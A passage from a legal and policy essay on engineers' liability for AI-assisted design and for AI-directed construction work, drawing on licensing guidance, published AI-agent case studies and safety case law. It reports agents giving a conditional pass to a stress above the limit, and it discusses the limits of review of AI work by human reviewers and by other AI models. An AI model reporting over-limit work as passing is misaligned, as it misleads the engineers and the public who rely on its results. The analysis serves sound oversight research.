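Victims suing for damages would have to prove that the engineer's breach caused their injuries, which the board did not have to prove in *Duncan*. For example, Duncan's drawings called for ordinary steel rods when they should have specified high-strength steel. The rods did not break, but the commission could still count the error against him.

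Custom would also matter more. Peck and Hoch found that the law had generally protected engineers who met the profession's minimum level of competence, even if better methods existed. If most firms come to trust the same AI model to design their steel joints, an engineer who also relied on it might be able to cite that common practice in defending against a claim for damages, but could still lose their licence in a state that follows *Duncan*.

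## Licensing boards and AI-assisted engineering

Under *Duncan*, an engineer who seals an AI's drawings would have to answer for them. Licensing boards have to decide how much of the work that engineer must still do, and they have only recently started. In October 2025, Florida's engineering board described regulators as "beginning to study" AI (FBPE, 2025).

The boards and professional bodies that have taken a position mostly apply the existing rule of responsible charge to AI-assisted work, which means engineers may seal only work they knew and controlled. That rule developed around drafters and junior engineers, who work slowly enough for someone to watch them, but an AI agent can finish a structural analysis in 22 minutes.

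### North Carolina's guidelines

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) describes what an engineer should do at each step in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, approved on 16 July 2025. The guidelines cover both AI that assists and AI that produces the final product. Most clauses apply a rule the state already had.

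The engineer must keep direct control, which means reviewing the work both while it is under way and at the end, with the authority to change or reject it at either point. If an agent finishes in minutes, the engineer can review the work under way only if the software makes the agent stop at set hold points.

As in California, the engineer must know the project well enough to answer questions about the decisions in it. Engineers should also not use AI on projects they are not already competent to do. A highway engineer could not take on the design of a hospital's frame just because the software can produce one.

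Engineers may give an AI only data that they have verified as accurate and complete, and nobody may change the data without the engineers' knowledge. Agents are useful partly because they fetch the data they need, such as a steel grade from a supplier's catalogue or soil values from an old report, but under this clause the engineer would have to check each item.

The engineer must also keep records of the inputs and outputs, the processing methods, any assessment of the AI tool and how the results were validated. Duncan, who testified to a calculation that his firm's files did not contain, would have had difficulty meeting this requirement. The clause also assumes that the engineer knows when someone has used AI, since an engineer cannot keep records of use they don't know about. According to NCSEA, the US council of structural engineers' associations, firms' policies on AI range from a ban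 to strong encouragement, and where the policy is unclear employees often turn to personal chatbot accounts.

The board cites no older rule for one of its requirements, that the engineer "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". The engineer must be able to reproduce the output but doesn't have to do so. Ordinary engineering software is allowed, which is necessary for a large building because nobody could analyse one by hand.

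"Reproducing the output" could mean that the engineer must be able to arrive at the same design as the AI or, on a looser reading, to show by conventional calculation that the AI's design is sound. Under a later clause, engineers should be able to understand, replicate and "if necessary" reproduce the results, but this doesn't settle which reading is intended.

### What other professional bodies ask

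Other bodies agree with North Carolina about who is responsible but give less detail about what that person must do. ASCE's *Policy Statement 573* (2024) states most bluntly why a human should stay in charge: AI "cannot be held accountable".

NCARB, the council of US architectural licensing boards, discussed AI with 150 board members in June 2024 and found them divided on how regulators should engage with it. Building Enclosure's *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture* reprints the position that followed. NCARB says that regulators should not limit technology that helps protect the public, that rating particular AI tools is outside its expertise, and that architects must remain in responsible control of everything under their seal. It left open whether the definition of responsible control suits AI and whether architects should have to disclose using it.

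Delegates to NCEES adopted a position statement on responsible AI use at their August 2025 meeting (NCEES, *Licensure Exchange*, October 2025). A position statement does not bind a state's engineers. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors forwarded it to licensees in a January 2026 letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, which pointed out that Idaho had not adopted the statement into law or rule.

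The NCEES model law has more influence on the states. Its 2023 definition of responsible charge required direct control and personal supervision, but the 2025 definition, in Samsami's paraphrase, requires full professional knowledge of and control over the work, including the ability to answer questions about the decisions made. An engineer would find it hard to supervise an agent that works overnight, but could come to know its work thoroughly the next day.

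European bodies have also kept to general principles. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) tells engineers to apply established principles such as competence, accountability and verification. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors went further with a standard that became mandatory for its members and regulated firms on 9 March 2026. They must keep a register of AI risks, but Samsami found that the standard does not specify what the register should contain, so a firm might comply with a page of general statements.

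The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) is still working out its advice. Its AI group has been collecting views from engineering firms, insurers and lawyers, according to NSPE's *AI and the Licensed Engineer*. Separately, NSPE wants licensure standards to apply to people who build AI that affects public safety.

Engineers are responsible for whatever they seal, whether or not they used AI. In the April 2026 issue of NCEES's *Licensure Exchange*, Monica Gilmore, who runs Mississippi's licensing board, asked, "Is that accountability enough?" If an engineer can't find the AI's mistakes, the seal gives the state someone to punish but does little to protect the public.

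### A bracket measured from a photograph

Engineers published several working AI agents in 2026, and the agents' errors show which of North Carolina's clauses would help. In *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, Wilke (2026) gave a team of nine agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, a photograph of a steel shelf bracket held in a hand. The agents estimated its dimensions, chose a design code, built a computer model with 171,504 points, ran seven stress analyses and wrote a report. The whole process took 22 minutes and cost about a dollar.

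The agents decided that the bracket should hold 20 kilograms, found that it could not, and redesigned it with steel twice as thick. Four automatic checks examined the model and the results along the way, and all four passed the work on the first attempt, one with a warning. Wilke later compared the agents' figures with measurements of the real bracket.

| Measurement | Agents' estimate | Real bracket |
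|---|---|---|
| Arm length | 125 mm | 150 mm |
| Thickness | 2.5 mm | 3.0 mm |
| Hole diameter | 5 mm | 6 mm |
| Nearest hole to the edge | 25 mm | 12.5 mm |
| Weight | 118 g | 170 g |

The agents gave most of their estimates a margin of about plus or minus 15 percent. Seven of the 13 real values fell outside the agents' margins.

These errors did not change the verdict on the original bracket, but only by luck. For a load P spread along an arm of length L, width b and thickness t, the bending stress is 3PL / (bt²). That gives 480 megapascals (MPa) with the agents' dimensions and 400 MPa with the real ones, both above the limit of 133 MPa, so the bracket fails either way. The agents had made the arm too short, which lowers the stress, and the steel too thin, which raises it.

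The redesign specified a new thickness of 5 mm, which removed the thickness error but left the length error. The agents calculated a stress of 157 MPa, which was already over the limit, and recorded a conditional pass. At the arm's real length, the stress would be about 188 MPa. This kind of steel starts to bend permanently at about 200 MPa, so the safety factor would be about 1.06, rather than the agents' figure of 1.28.

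Any engineer could reproduce the formula without AI, so the bracket passes the reproduction test on either reading of the central calculation. But an engineer who used the agents' dimensions would get the same wrong answer. The clause on verified inputs would help, because someone would have to measure the bracket. Newer models may well read photographs better, but a single photograph gives even a very good model little information about thickness.

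The automatic checks could not have found the problem because they compared the model with the photograph, with design formulas and with itself. Wilke concludes that a professional engineer has to review and sign off on any such analysis.

### A wind turbine foundation that passed an outside review

Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, used an AI agent to design something much larger, the floating steel foundation for a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. The agent, called The AI Engineer, turned written requirements into a starting shape, then ran conventional engineering software to remove material that carried little load and to resize each part. When a calculation failed or a design broke a limit, the agent changed its plan and tried again.

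The resulting design used 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, compared with 278 for TuQiang, a design that more than 200 researchers and engineers had developed over two years. This saves 8.1 percent, or 450 tonnes for one turbine, and the calculated stresses, fatigue and motions stayed within their limits.

Yu and colleagues then sent the design to the China Classification Society, a body that checks ships and offshore structures against published rules. Its experts asked three rounds of questions about the design's rationale and stability, its strength and fatigue life, and its moorings. After some refinements, they issued an Approval in Principle. The approval covers the concept, and detailed design and construction remain human work.

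This is strong evidence that an agent can produce a design that human experts accept. It is weaker evidence for the paper's claim that the agent's built-in reviewer predicts what regulators will approve. The reviewer scores each design out of 100, and only the top-scoring one, with 91, went to the society. Even if half of all such designs would fail, a single submission would pass half the time. Steel use and cost also make up 55 percent of the score, although a design must separately meet strength and stability limits.

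The two readings of the reproduction rule give different answers in this case. The agent saved the input files for every calculation, so an engineer could rerun them without the AI, and Yu and colleagues say that the same inputs give the same results. But the search for the shape can't be reliably repeated, because the language model's planning decisions vary from run to run. An engineer could confirm that the foundation is strong enough but probably could not arrive at the same foundation, and the agent might not either.

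The strict reading therefore seems too strict, because it would hold AI to a standard that nobody applies to people. Two good engineers given the same brief will draw different foundations, and Bird did not have to show that he would have drawn McInnis's warehouse. The looser reading can at least be satisfied. Yu and colleagues want the human engineer who submits a design to remain ultimately accountable for it, which makes sense only if that engineer can check it.

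### An ammonia plant that grew on paper

In the third case, the problems were ones the checks had not been written to find. In *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026), agents designed a plant that makes ammonia from natural gas. They wrote simulation files, piping drawings, a hazard study and equipment datasheets in 56 sessions that cost $224 in computing. Programs then checked the files against written rules, such as one requiring every instrument on a drawing to appear in the instrument list.

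Schweidtmann tested the checks by planting errors. People who knew the rules wrote the first 19, and the checks caught them all. A separate AI session that could not see the rules then wrote 12 more. The checks identified 4 of these, reported only that something had changed for 5, and reported nothing for the other 3. One of the 5 was a relief valve, which lets pressure out before a vessel bursts, set to open above the pressure the vessel was built for. Another was the choice of plain carbon steel for a drum at −33 °C, where such steel can turn brittle.

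Then Schweidtmann asked an agent to raise the plant's output from 1,500 to 1,800 tonnes a day. It worked for 49 minutes, cost $8.55 and updated 128 of the 161 files that the change should have affected. The checks reported no errors. But the agent had raised the flows without enlarging the pipes and vessels, which were still sized for 1,500 tonnes. The fluid in 36 pipes would now move faster than the design allowed.

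No rule compared the flow in a pipe with the pipe's size. The Hyatt Regency mistake was similar, in that someone approved a change that put more load on a part and nobody recalculated the part. The agent behaved better than Duncan did, though, because it calculated that 36 pipes were overloaded, reported that it had not resized the plant, and warned against trusting its cost figures. The checks had also left 252 warnings and four failed approval stages, two of which had failed before the change. An engineer would have known that the job was unfinished after reading everything, but not from the error count alone.

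The missing calculation is easy. If 20 percent more fluid goes through the same pipe, it moves 20 percent faster. Any competent process engineer could reproduce that without AI, and so would meet North Carolina's test while sealing the undersized plant. The rule requires the engineer to be able to do the calculation, which makes the public safer only if someone does it.

### Reviewers who agree with the machine

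The main objection to all the guidance is that boards and professional bodies rely on a human to catch the AI's errors, and people are often poor at catching a machine's errors. Psychologists have studied automation bias for about four decades. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in 2010 and concluded, according to Tan's *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), that the bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training alone does not prevent it.

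Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In errors of omission, people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, as an engineer would if they saw the ammonia plant's clean error count and never thought about pipe sizes. In errors of commission, people follow wrong advice, as a workshop would if it made the 5 mm bracket from the agents' report.

Other findings suggest that AI agents will make matters worse. Samsami cites a 2017 finding by Lyell and Coiera that people check less when checking takes effort and the output is complex. A plant design spread over 161 files takes great effort to check. According to Tan, Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that people accepted an AI's recommendations more often when it explained them, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. Wilke's last agent writes a report that explains why the bracket fails and how to fix it. The report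 helps when the dimensions are right, but a reviewer may find it just as persuasive when they are wrong.

Samsami also draws on Ben Green's work on government rules that require a person to review an algorithm's output. Green found that these rules often make people responsible for reviews they lack the information, time or standing to do properly. Such reviews make the system look legitimate without controlling it. Licensing boards should take this seriously, because a seal is meant to reassure people who can't check the work themselves.

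The objection doesn't show that engineers should stop reviewing. The China Classification Society's experts reviewed an AI's design closely enough to send three rounds of queries. But they were independent, had a checklist, and did the review as their whole job. An engineer whose firm bought an agent to save time works under different conditions.

### Making the review real

One response is to make reviewers think before they agree. Samsami reports that Buçinca and colleagues showed in 2021 that deliberately adding friction to the review measurably reduces over-reliance on AI. A board could add such friction by changing the reproduction rule. It could require engineers to calculate every part whose failure could kill someone before they see the AI's answer, instead of asking only that they be capable of reproducing the output. At the Hyatt Regency, that would have meant calculating the walkway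 joints. This would use up some of the time the AI saved, but would take much less time than redoing the whole design.

Samsami proposes stating review capacity as a number and comparing it with the volume of work to be reviewed, in a form that an auditor can check. If an engineer needed ten minutes to review each of the 128 files that the agent changed for the ammonia plant's capacity increase, the review would take about 21 hours. The engineer could review roughly two such changes in a 40-hour week, while the agent could make nearly 50. Unless the firm slows the agent down or hires more reviewers, most of the work will go out unread. Even before AI, O'Beirne's architect sealed up to ten projects a week, and a ten-project week left at most four hours for each.

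Hours of review don't show that anyone was paying attention, however. A firm could measure attention by planting errors in the work, as Schweidtmann did with his checks, and counting how many the engineer finds. The result would give a board more information than a signature does. Tan gives the formula for interpreting it. If a reviewer misses a share p of errors, the chance of catching all n planted ones is (1 − p) to the power n. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives a p of roughly 3/n. A reviewer who catches 60 planted errors out of 60 therefore probably misses fewer than one in 20, provided that the planted errors resemble the real ones. Showing a miss rate below one in 100 would take about 300 planted errors, all of them caught.

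Firms could also give the reviewer less to read. Tan divided the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing, into 17 tasks and decided in advance how to accept each one. A program checked the AI's drawing file against 23 fixed requirements, and conventional software calculated the stresses without AI. Some of the stresses were comfortably low, but Tan had not shown that the result would hold on a finer computer model, so the analysis could not pass automatically and an engineer had to decide. Wilke's agents gave a conditional pass to a stress above the limit and moved on.

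Under Tan's arrangement, the engineer spends time on the questions that programs can't settle. The weakness, as Schweidtmann found, is that a program tests only what someone thought to write down, so somebody still has to ask what is missing.

Review by a second AI is worth having as an extra filter, but it lacks the independence that makes third-party inspection valuable. Wilke argues that a separate reviewing agent exposes errors that a single agent would miss, even when both run on the same model. In the ammonia project, the reviewing agents sent work back 13 times. But they ran on the same model as the design agents, and Schweidtmann accepts that their reviews show only what the model can catch in its own work. Using a reviewer from a different company may not help much either. Tan cites a 2025 comparison by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that errors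 overlapped substantially, even between models from different companies.

All of these remedies need engineers who can spot what the machine missed. Schweidtmann notes that junior engineers learn their judgement through the routine checking that agents now take over. North Carolina's competence clause forbids engineers to use AI where they lack established competence, but it doesn't give them a way to gain it. Schweidtmann suggests having juniors review and challenge the agents' work, which might build that competence if firms let them work slowly.

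### How a board would find out

Licensing boards depend heavily on complaints to learn when an engineer has broken a rule. Clinton Campbell, a public member of Arizona's board, writes in the same April issue as Gilmore that boards should prioritize failures of supervision and misuse of seals. In some states, though, the law now limits an investigation to what the complainant alleged, even when the board finds other problems.

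That restriction could matter a great deal for AI-assisted engineering. A client may complain about a sagging floor without knowing that an AI agent designed it and that the engineer spent only ten minutes on the drawings. In a state with such a law, the board might never get to ask about supervision. The records North Carolina requires would show how the engineer supervised the work, but only if someone is allowed to request them.

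Chantell Cornett, another public member of the Arizona board, argues in the June 2026 issue of NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* that investigators handling complaints should ask whether AI was the right tool, as well as whether the engineer used it. They should also ask whether the engineer used it properly and under professional oversight, and accepted full responsibility for the result. She would have firms use AI for scheduling and correspondence before using it on anything sealed.

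Her questions are sensible, but an investigator can ask them only after learning that an AI was involved. A note beside the seal stating which parts an AI produced, who checked them, and how would tell the client and the board from the start. If the note were false, a board could prove that more easily than it could prove a careless review. In 2024, NCARB listed disclosure as a matter for further study, and it looks like the easiest of the open questions to settle.

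## Who answers for directing dangerous work

A professional seal covers drawings, but the people who build from them take orders from foremen and site managers, who usually have no licence for a board to revoke. When someone dies because of an order, a court or safety regulator has to decide who answers for it, which mostly depends on who had power over the work and who knew about the danger. An AI that instructs a crew and receives every camera feed could have more power over the work, and know more about its dangers, than any foreman. Canada and the United States treat the people who direct dangerous work quite differently, as two construction disasters show.

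### A swing stage on Christmas Eve

On 24 December 2009, Metron Construction was repairing balconies on the 14th floor of a Toronto apartment block. Five workers and their foreman were using a swing stage, a platform that hangs from the roof on cables. They had two lifelines, but only one worker had attached himself. As the stage was descending, the brackets joining its sections broke. The foreman and four workers fell, and four of the five died. The worker on the lifeline was pulled to safety.

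According to OHS Insider's *Project Manager Convicted of Criminal Negligence in Christmas Eve Scaffolding Collapse*, the project manager, Vadim Kazenelson, knew that six people would share two lifelines. He let them board with their tools without checking whether the stage could carry the weight, and later boarded it himself without a lifeline.

The case against him rested on section 217.1 of Canada's Criminal Code, which Parliament added after the 1992 Westray coal mine disaster killed 26 miners in Nova Scotia. It requires "every one" who directs another person's work, or has the authority to do so, to take reasonable steps to protect that person and anybody else from bodily harm. Breaking this duty is not an offence in itself, according to the annotated text *Duty of persons directing work*, but it can support a charge of criminal negligence, which requires prosecutors to prove a "wanton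 and reckless disregard" for other people's lives or safety.

Kazenelson clearly had authority to direct the crew. The workers reported to the foreman, who reported to him, and he routinely gave orders to both. He was also there when the stage fell. The court found that his conduct was a "marked and substantial departure" from that of a reasonable supervisor. Harper (2016), writing for the law firm Osler, notes that Kazenelson had trained in fall protection and taught it to others. He had raised the shortage of lifelines that day. The judge, in a passage quoted by Mondaq, found that he weighed the risk against Metron's interest in keeping the work going and "decided to take a chance".

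Kazenelson's defence argued that the workers had seen the shortage and boarded anyway, and that the stage was defective. Nobody had load-tested its newly modified design. Neither argument prevented his conviction. According to Aird & Berlis' *Court of Appeal Upholds Decision in Kazenelson Criminal Negligence Case* (2018), the trial judge reasoned that workers who accept dangerous conditions do not always have a truly voluntary choice, and that letting their acceptance count in a manager's favour would undermine the law's purpose. Kazenelson received three and a half years in prison, and in January 2018 Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld both the conviction and the sentence.

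Metron pleaded guilty to criminal negligence for what the dead foreman did and failed to do, because the law counted him as one of its senior officers. The Court of Appeal raised Metron's fine from $200,000 to $750,000. Metron's director paid $90,000 for safety offences, including failing to give written fall-protection instructions in the workers' own languages. The company that supplied the stage paid $350,000 and its director $50,000.

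Kazenelson was only the second individual convicted of criminal negligence under the Westray amendments, according to Ius Laboris' *Jail sentence for supervisor involved in fatal work accident upheld on appeal* (2018).

### An owner that had handed over control

Ontario's ordinary safety law is easier to break than the Criminal Code and applies to more people. In September 2015, a road grader reversing through an intersection in Greater Sudbury hit and killed a pedestrian. The city had hired a contractor, Interpaving, to repair a water main. Interpaving had breached the regulations by not fencing off the work or posting a signaller, and a court convicted the company as the driver's employer.

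Prosecutors charged the city as an employer too. Ontario's statute defines an employer as anyone who employs workers or contracts for their services. The city replied that it had handed control of the repair to Interpaving, and a trial judge acquitted it. The case reached the Supreme Court of Canada, whose *Case in Brief* (2023) explains the result. Justice Sheilah Martin found that prosecutors do not have to prove control to show that an employer broke its duty. Control matters only afterwards, if the employer argues that it took every reasonable precaution, a defence known as due diligence.

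Four judges took this view, and the other four would have allowed the city's appeal. The tie left the Ontario Court of Appeal's ruling against the city in place, but no majority of the Supreme Court supported the reasoning. In 2024 an Ontario judge accepted that the city had shown due diligence, so it was not punished.

### L'Ambiance Plaza

The American disaster was much larger and led to no judgment about who was to blame. L'Ambiance Plaza was an apartment building under construction in Bridgeport, Connecticut. Its builders used the lift-slab method, in which a crew casts the floors at ground level and then jacks them up the columns. The building collapsed on 23 April 1987, killing 28 workers.

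OSHA investigated with help from the National Bureau of Standards. It charged several contractors and levied the highest fines in its history, according to *Mediation that Worked* (1989). The agency proposed a penalty of $2,519,000 for Texstar, one of the contractors, and asked the Justice Department to consider criminal prosecution. Meanwhile, a panel of federal and state mediators tried to settle all the litigation at once.

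Under OSHA's *Settlement Agreement* of November 1988, Texstar paid $300,000, about 12 percent of the proposed penalty, as partial restitution for investigation and litigation costs. OSHA also dropped its penalties in several other cases against Texstar and a related company. Texstar admitted no wrongdoing, and both sides agreed that nobody could use the settlement as evidence in any other proceeding. A settlement can pay bereaved families years sooner than a trial, but this one left no ruling on who should have stopped the lifting.

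Even after a full trial, a manager in Kazenelson's position might not have been convicted, because he was an employee. The federal safety statute makes it a crime for an employer to kill a worker by wilfully breaking a safety standard, with a maximum of six months in prison for a first offence. State prosecutors can charge managers with manslaughter, though, and occasionally do.

### Engineers who advised but did not supervise

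Two smaller accidents in 1988 led to the main federal rulings on engineers who influence dangerous work without running it.

In December, a contractor was pouring concrete floors for a new building at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts. Part of the second floor needed two layers of concrete with insulation between them. The contractor's superintendent, Dwight Mitchell, noticed the metal decking sagging elsewhere on that floor and phoned Paul Kelley, the project manager at the structural engineers, Simpson, Gumpertz & Heger. Kelley said the sag was normal. Mitchell then explained that he planned to pour both layers that day. Kelley thought for a minute and said, "I don't see any problem with it." The decking did not have the props it needed to hold that much wet concrete, and it collapsed, injuring five workers.

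OSHA cited the engineers and proposed a $1,000 penalty. They won before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears challenges to OSHA's citations, and then before the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for New England. In *Reich v. Simpson, Gumpertz & Heger* (1993), the court read the construction standards as requiring employers to protect the places where their own employees work. The engineers visited the site only periodically, had no office there, and had nobody there that day, so it was not their place of employment. The court added that Kelley's reassurance might have breached some other legal duty.

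A month before the Worcester collapse, methane exploded in a sewer tunnel in Milwaukee. A monitor on the boring machine had detected the gas, and the contractor, Healy, had evacuated the tunnel but left the power on. Seventeen minutes later, three supervisors went back in. The explosion killed them, probably after one of them tried to use a pump that was not explosion-proof.

OSHA cited the consulting engineers, CH2M Hill, as well as Healy. CH2M Hill had investigated methane in a neighbouring tunnel, drafted the contract clause on electrical equipment and told Healy which equipment the clause covered. An administrative judge fined the firm $5,000 for each of 40 violations. The Seventh Circuit's *Ch2m Hill, Inc., Petitioner, v. Alexis Herman, Secretary of Labor* (1999) cancelled the fines. The court, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, found that CH2M Hill could report breaches of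 contract but could not make Healy fix them, and that only the sewer district could stop the work.

The district's director of construction testified that he did not think he knew enough to make safety recommendations. The district therefore lacked the knowledge to act on the methane risk, although it had the power. CH2M Hill understood the risk but had no power to act on it, and the court refused to blame the firm for the district's failure to hire qualified people.

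The Commission usually tests whether a firm that does no building work itself exercises "substantial supervision" over the construction. Its decisions and the appeal in *CH2M Hill* show how the test works.

| Firm | Role on the project | Did the construction standards apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Bertrand Goldberg (1976) | Architect and construction manager that could stop work until problems were fixed | Yes |
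| Bechtel (1976) | Construction manager that coordinated the safety programme | Yes |
| Kulka (1992) | Construction manager that reviewed contractors' safety programmes and gave general instructions | Yes |
| Skidmore, Owings & Merrill (1977) | Inspected the Sears Tower and could have faulty work redone, but could not direct methods | No |
| Simpson, Gumpertz & Heger (1992) | Designed the structure, inspected it and answered questions | No |
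| CH2M Hill (1999) | Investigated hazards and drafted contract changes, but could not stop work | No |

Architects and engineers have written their contracts with this kind of distinction in mind. Starting in the 1960s, the American Institute of Architects replaced "supervision" with "observation" in its standard forms, because a firm that promises to supervise can be blamed for whatever it fails to prevent. The Worcester engineers' contract used the institute's standard wording, which disclaimed responsibility for "construction means, methods, techniques, sequences or procedures" and made the contractor solely responsible for them.

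Contract wording helps a firm only if it matches the firm's actual role. The Seventh Circuit gave weight to CH2M Hill's contract because the firm in practice lacked the powers the contract denied it, but warned that "perfunctory language" would not protect a firm whose actual role was different.

In October 2019 the Hard Rock Hotel in New Orleans partly collapsed during construction, killing three people. Heaslip Engineering, which designed the structure, had agreed only to visit the site at intervals and become "generally familiar" with the work. It said its engineer made no more than six visits that year to inspect the steel. OSHA counted at least 20 visits to the site, ten of them while the steel was going up. The engineer also told OSHA that he gave the builder instructions and "expected" the builder to comply.

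In OSHRC's *Order Denying Respondent's Motion for Summary Judgment* (July 2022), a Commission judge refused to end the case without a hearing. She held that the First Circuit's ruling did not bind the Commission and conflicted with Commission precedents.

### Knowing about the danger

The Worcester and Milwaukee rulings concerned federal safety citations. An injured worker, or the family of one who died, can also sue under state law, where knowing about a hazard may be enough to create a duty.

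The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Carvalho v. Toll Bros. and Developers* (1996) arose from the death of Francisco Carvalho in a trench collapse. The trench was 13 feet deep and its sides were unsupported. The project engineer's contract required the engineer to have an inspector on the site, and the inspector was watching when the walls fell. He admitted that he knew such a trench could be dangerous and that he would not want to be in it himself, according to vLex's *Carvalho v. Toll Bros. and Developers*.

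The trial judge ruled that the engineer owed Carvalho no duty, but the state's highest court disagreed. According to ConstructionRisk (2011), the rule is that an engineer who observes the work and can be taken to know of a dangerous condition must use reasonable care towards the worker.

A Pennsylvania appeals court reached the opposite result in a very similar case, *Herczeg v. Hampton Township Municipal Authority*. Steven Wagner, a worker, died in an unshored trench, and the plaintiff alleged that the engineer knew of the danger. The court held that such knowledge would not make the engineer liable.

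New Jersey courts also limit the rule. In a 2019 decision published by New Jersey Courts, an appeals court refused to apply *Carvalho* to defendants who had left the methods to an experienced contractor. Their representative visited occasionally, sometimes for only five or ten minutes, and did not direct the work.

### If an AI gave the orders

No court has ruled on an AI that directed construction work, so how these laws would apply is open to argument. Suppose Metron had replaced its foreman with an AI agent that planned the repairs, sent the workers instructions by phone and watched them through cameras, much as Andon Labs' agents ran a shop and a café.

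An AI agent could easily notice the missing lifelines, since a camera system can count six people and two ropes, but Kazenelson noticed the shortage too. The agent would do better only if it stopped the job, for example by locking the stage's motors until everyone aboard had attached a line. If Metron had told it to put the deadline first, it might have taken the same risk he did.

Section 217.1 of Canada's Criminal Code applies to "every one", which the Code defines to include companies and other organisations as well as human beings. An AI agent is none of these, so it could not be guilty under the section. The section does cover people who have the authority to direct work, whether or not they use it. A project manager who lets an agent give all the instructions can still overrule it, and so probably still owes the workers the section's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent bodily harm.

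Convicting that manager would be harder. Kazenelson knew about the lifelines and went ahead. A manager who trusted the agent and never saw the stage would not have weighed the risk, so prosecutors would have to argue that trusting the agent was a marked and substantial departure from what a reasonable supervisor would do. That seems provable if the manager had muted the agent's alerts, but much less so if the agent had run 50 sites without trouble. Prosecutors might also settle for charging whichever human was nearest, which is how some people see the conviction of a backup driver after a fatal self-driving crash.

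A criminal case against the company could run into the same difficulty. Metron was guilty because of the conduct of its foreman, who counted as a senior officer. Under the Code, senior officers are people, such as directors, employees and contractors, who help set policy or manage an important part of the business. With software in the foreman's place, prosecutors would need to find a human further up whose own conduct fell far short of the expected standard, perhaps the executive who bought the agent and set its deadlines. In a large firm, several people may each have made a small part of that decision. The Code helps by letting courts consider senior officers' failures together, but prosecutors would still have to prove those failures.

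Ordinary safety law mostly avoids this problem, because the employer's duty doesn't depend on anyone's guilty state of mind. Sudbury could point to a contractor that was itself an employer and had been convicted. A company that hands control to software has no second employer to share the blame. It would have to show due diligence, with evidence that it tested the agent on this kind of work, monitored it and could step in.

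It would also have to show that the agent could act on what it found. Loewenberg, a lawyer, told *Canadian Lawyer* that Kazenelson's case shows that a supervisor may delegate safety only to someone with "the ability to remedy the defect". An agent that can only send messages cannot hang another lifeline, so someone on the roof must be able and required to do it.

### Whether software can be a competent person

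In the United States, the nearest equivalent to the foreman's legal role is OSHA's competent person. The rule applies well beyond trenches and requires competent persons to make "frequent and regular inspections" of job sites, materials and equipment, according to the regulation as quoted by the law firm Jackson Lewis.

Software could arguably fill the role, because the employer chooses who fills it and OSHA requires no licence. An agent would have both abilities the role requires if it spotted hazards reliably and the employer had authorized it to halt machines and order people out.

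The wording of the law counts against software being the competent person, though, because the statute behind the rules defines a "person" as an individual, a company or some other organised group of people. If a company could be the competent person by acting through its software, as a lawyer might argue, then every employer could be its own competent person and the requirement would mean nothing.

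Part of the job is also physical. Under OSHA's method for classifying soil, the competent person must do at least one visual test and one manual test, such as pressing a thumb into a fresh lump of earth. A camera can do the visual test, and a robot might one day do the manual one. For now, it is sensible to have a human competent person who uses the AI to help watch for hazards and can act on its warnings without asking anyone.

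An employer that named software as its competent person would risk a citation even if nobody got hurt. If a trench collapsed, the employer would be responsible for the missing inspection as well as the missing shoring.

### When the camera has the evidence

To prove a breach of a safety standard, OSHA must show that the employer knew of the hazard or could have known with reasonable diligence. A company usually knows of hazards through its supervisors. According to Justia's *P. Gioioso & Sons, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Admin* (2012), the First Circuit upheld $33,700 in fines over a trench because an employer answers for what its supervisors know or reasonably should know.

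If an AI supervisor identifies a hazard, the employer's claim that no human knew should be a weak defense. The methane monitor in the Milwaukee tunnel was also a machine, but an employer that ignored its alarm could hardly have claimed ignorance. A time-stamped record showing that the AI identified an unshored trench at 9:10, and that workers were still in it at 9:50, would be better evidence than OSHA usually gets.

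The employer has a stronger argument if the system produces many false alarms. Suppose it sends 200 alerts a day and only four are real. At two minutes each, checking them all would take one person six hours and 40 minutes. An employer that missed one of the four might persuade a judge that it had been reasonably diligent, though the judge might ask why it kept using such an unreliable system. If the AI sent no alert, the question would be whether a human foreman would have spotted the hazard. An employer that had removed the foreman to save money would find it hard to argue that the foreman would have missed it too.

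The AI's supplier is a separate employer, and its legal position depends on where the site is. An agent that instructs crews and can stop a machine looks more like Bertrand Goldberg, the architect with power to stop the work, than like CH2M Hill, so the federal construction standards might bind its supplier on a site in Chicago. In Boston the supplier could answer that it had no employees on the site, as Simpson, Gumpertz & Heger did. That defence would be far too easy for a remote AI company to use, since its software could direct the whole job while its staff stayed in their office.

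If a worker's family sued in New Jersey, a supplier that had contracted to monitor every trench might owe the workers a duty under *Carvalho*, particularly if its system had flagged the trench. The supplier would reply that none of its staff saw the footage, whereas the inspector in *Carvalho* was at the trench. In Pennsylvania, the supplier might not need that argument to defeat the claim.

Suppliers will probably follow the architects and call their product "observation" or "decision support". The Seventh Circuit's warning about perfunctory language should apply to them. If the agent instructs workers all day and the site manager approves its instructions in bulk, the label is inaccurate.

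A more worrying response would be for a supplier to change the product to fit the label. The power to stop work is one of the clearest signs of supervision, so a supplier can reduce its legal exposure by selling an AI that detects hazards but cannot stop work. This would recreate CH2M Hill's position in the Milwaukee tunnel.

A contractor buying the system for its own crew has little reason to accept a weaker tool, since it already has a duty to protect those workers and gains nothing from the change. A general contractor might have a reason. OSHA can hold it responsible for other firms' violations that its "supervisory authority and control over the worksite" should have let it prevent or detect, according to a Commission decision quoted by the law firm Johnson & Bell. An agent that watches every subcontractor's crew and can stop them all would make that control much easier to prove.

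## Bridges: a failed review and a rule that the inspector be there

The engineers who understood the danger in the Milwaukee tunnel had no power to stop the work. In March 2018, five organisations knew that a new footbridge in Miami was cracking. Each could have halted the work or sought to close the road underneath, but none did, and the bridge collapsed onto traffic.

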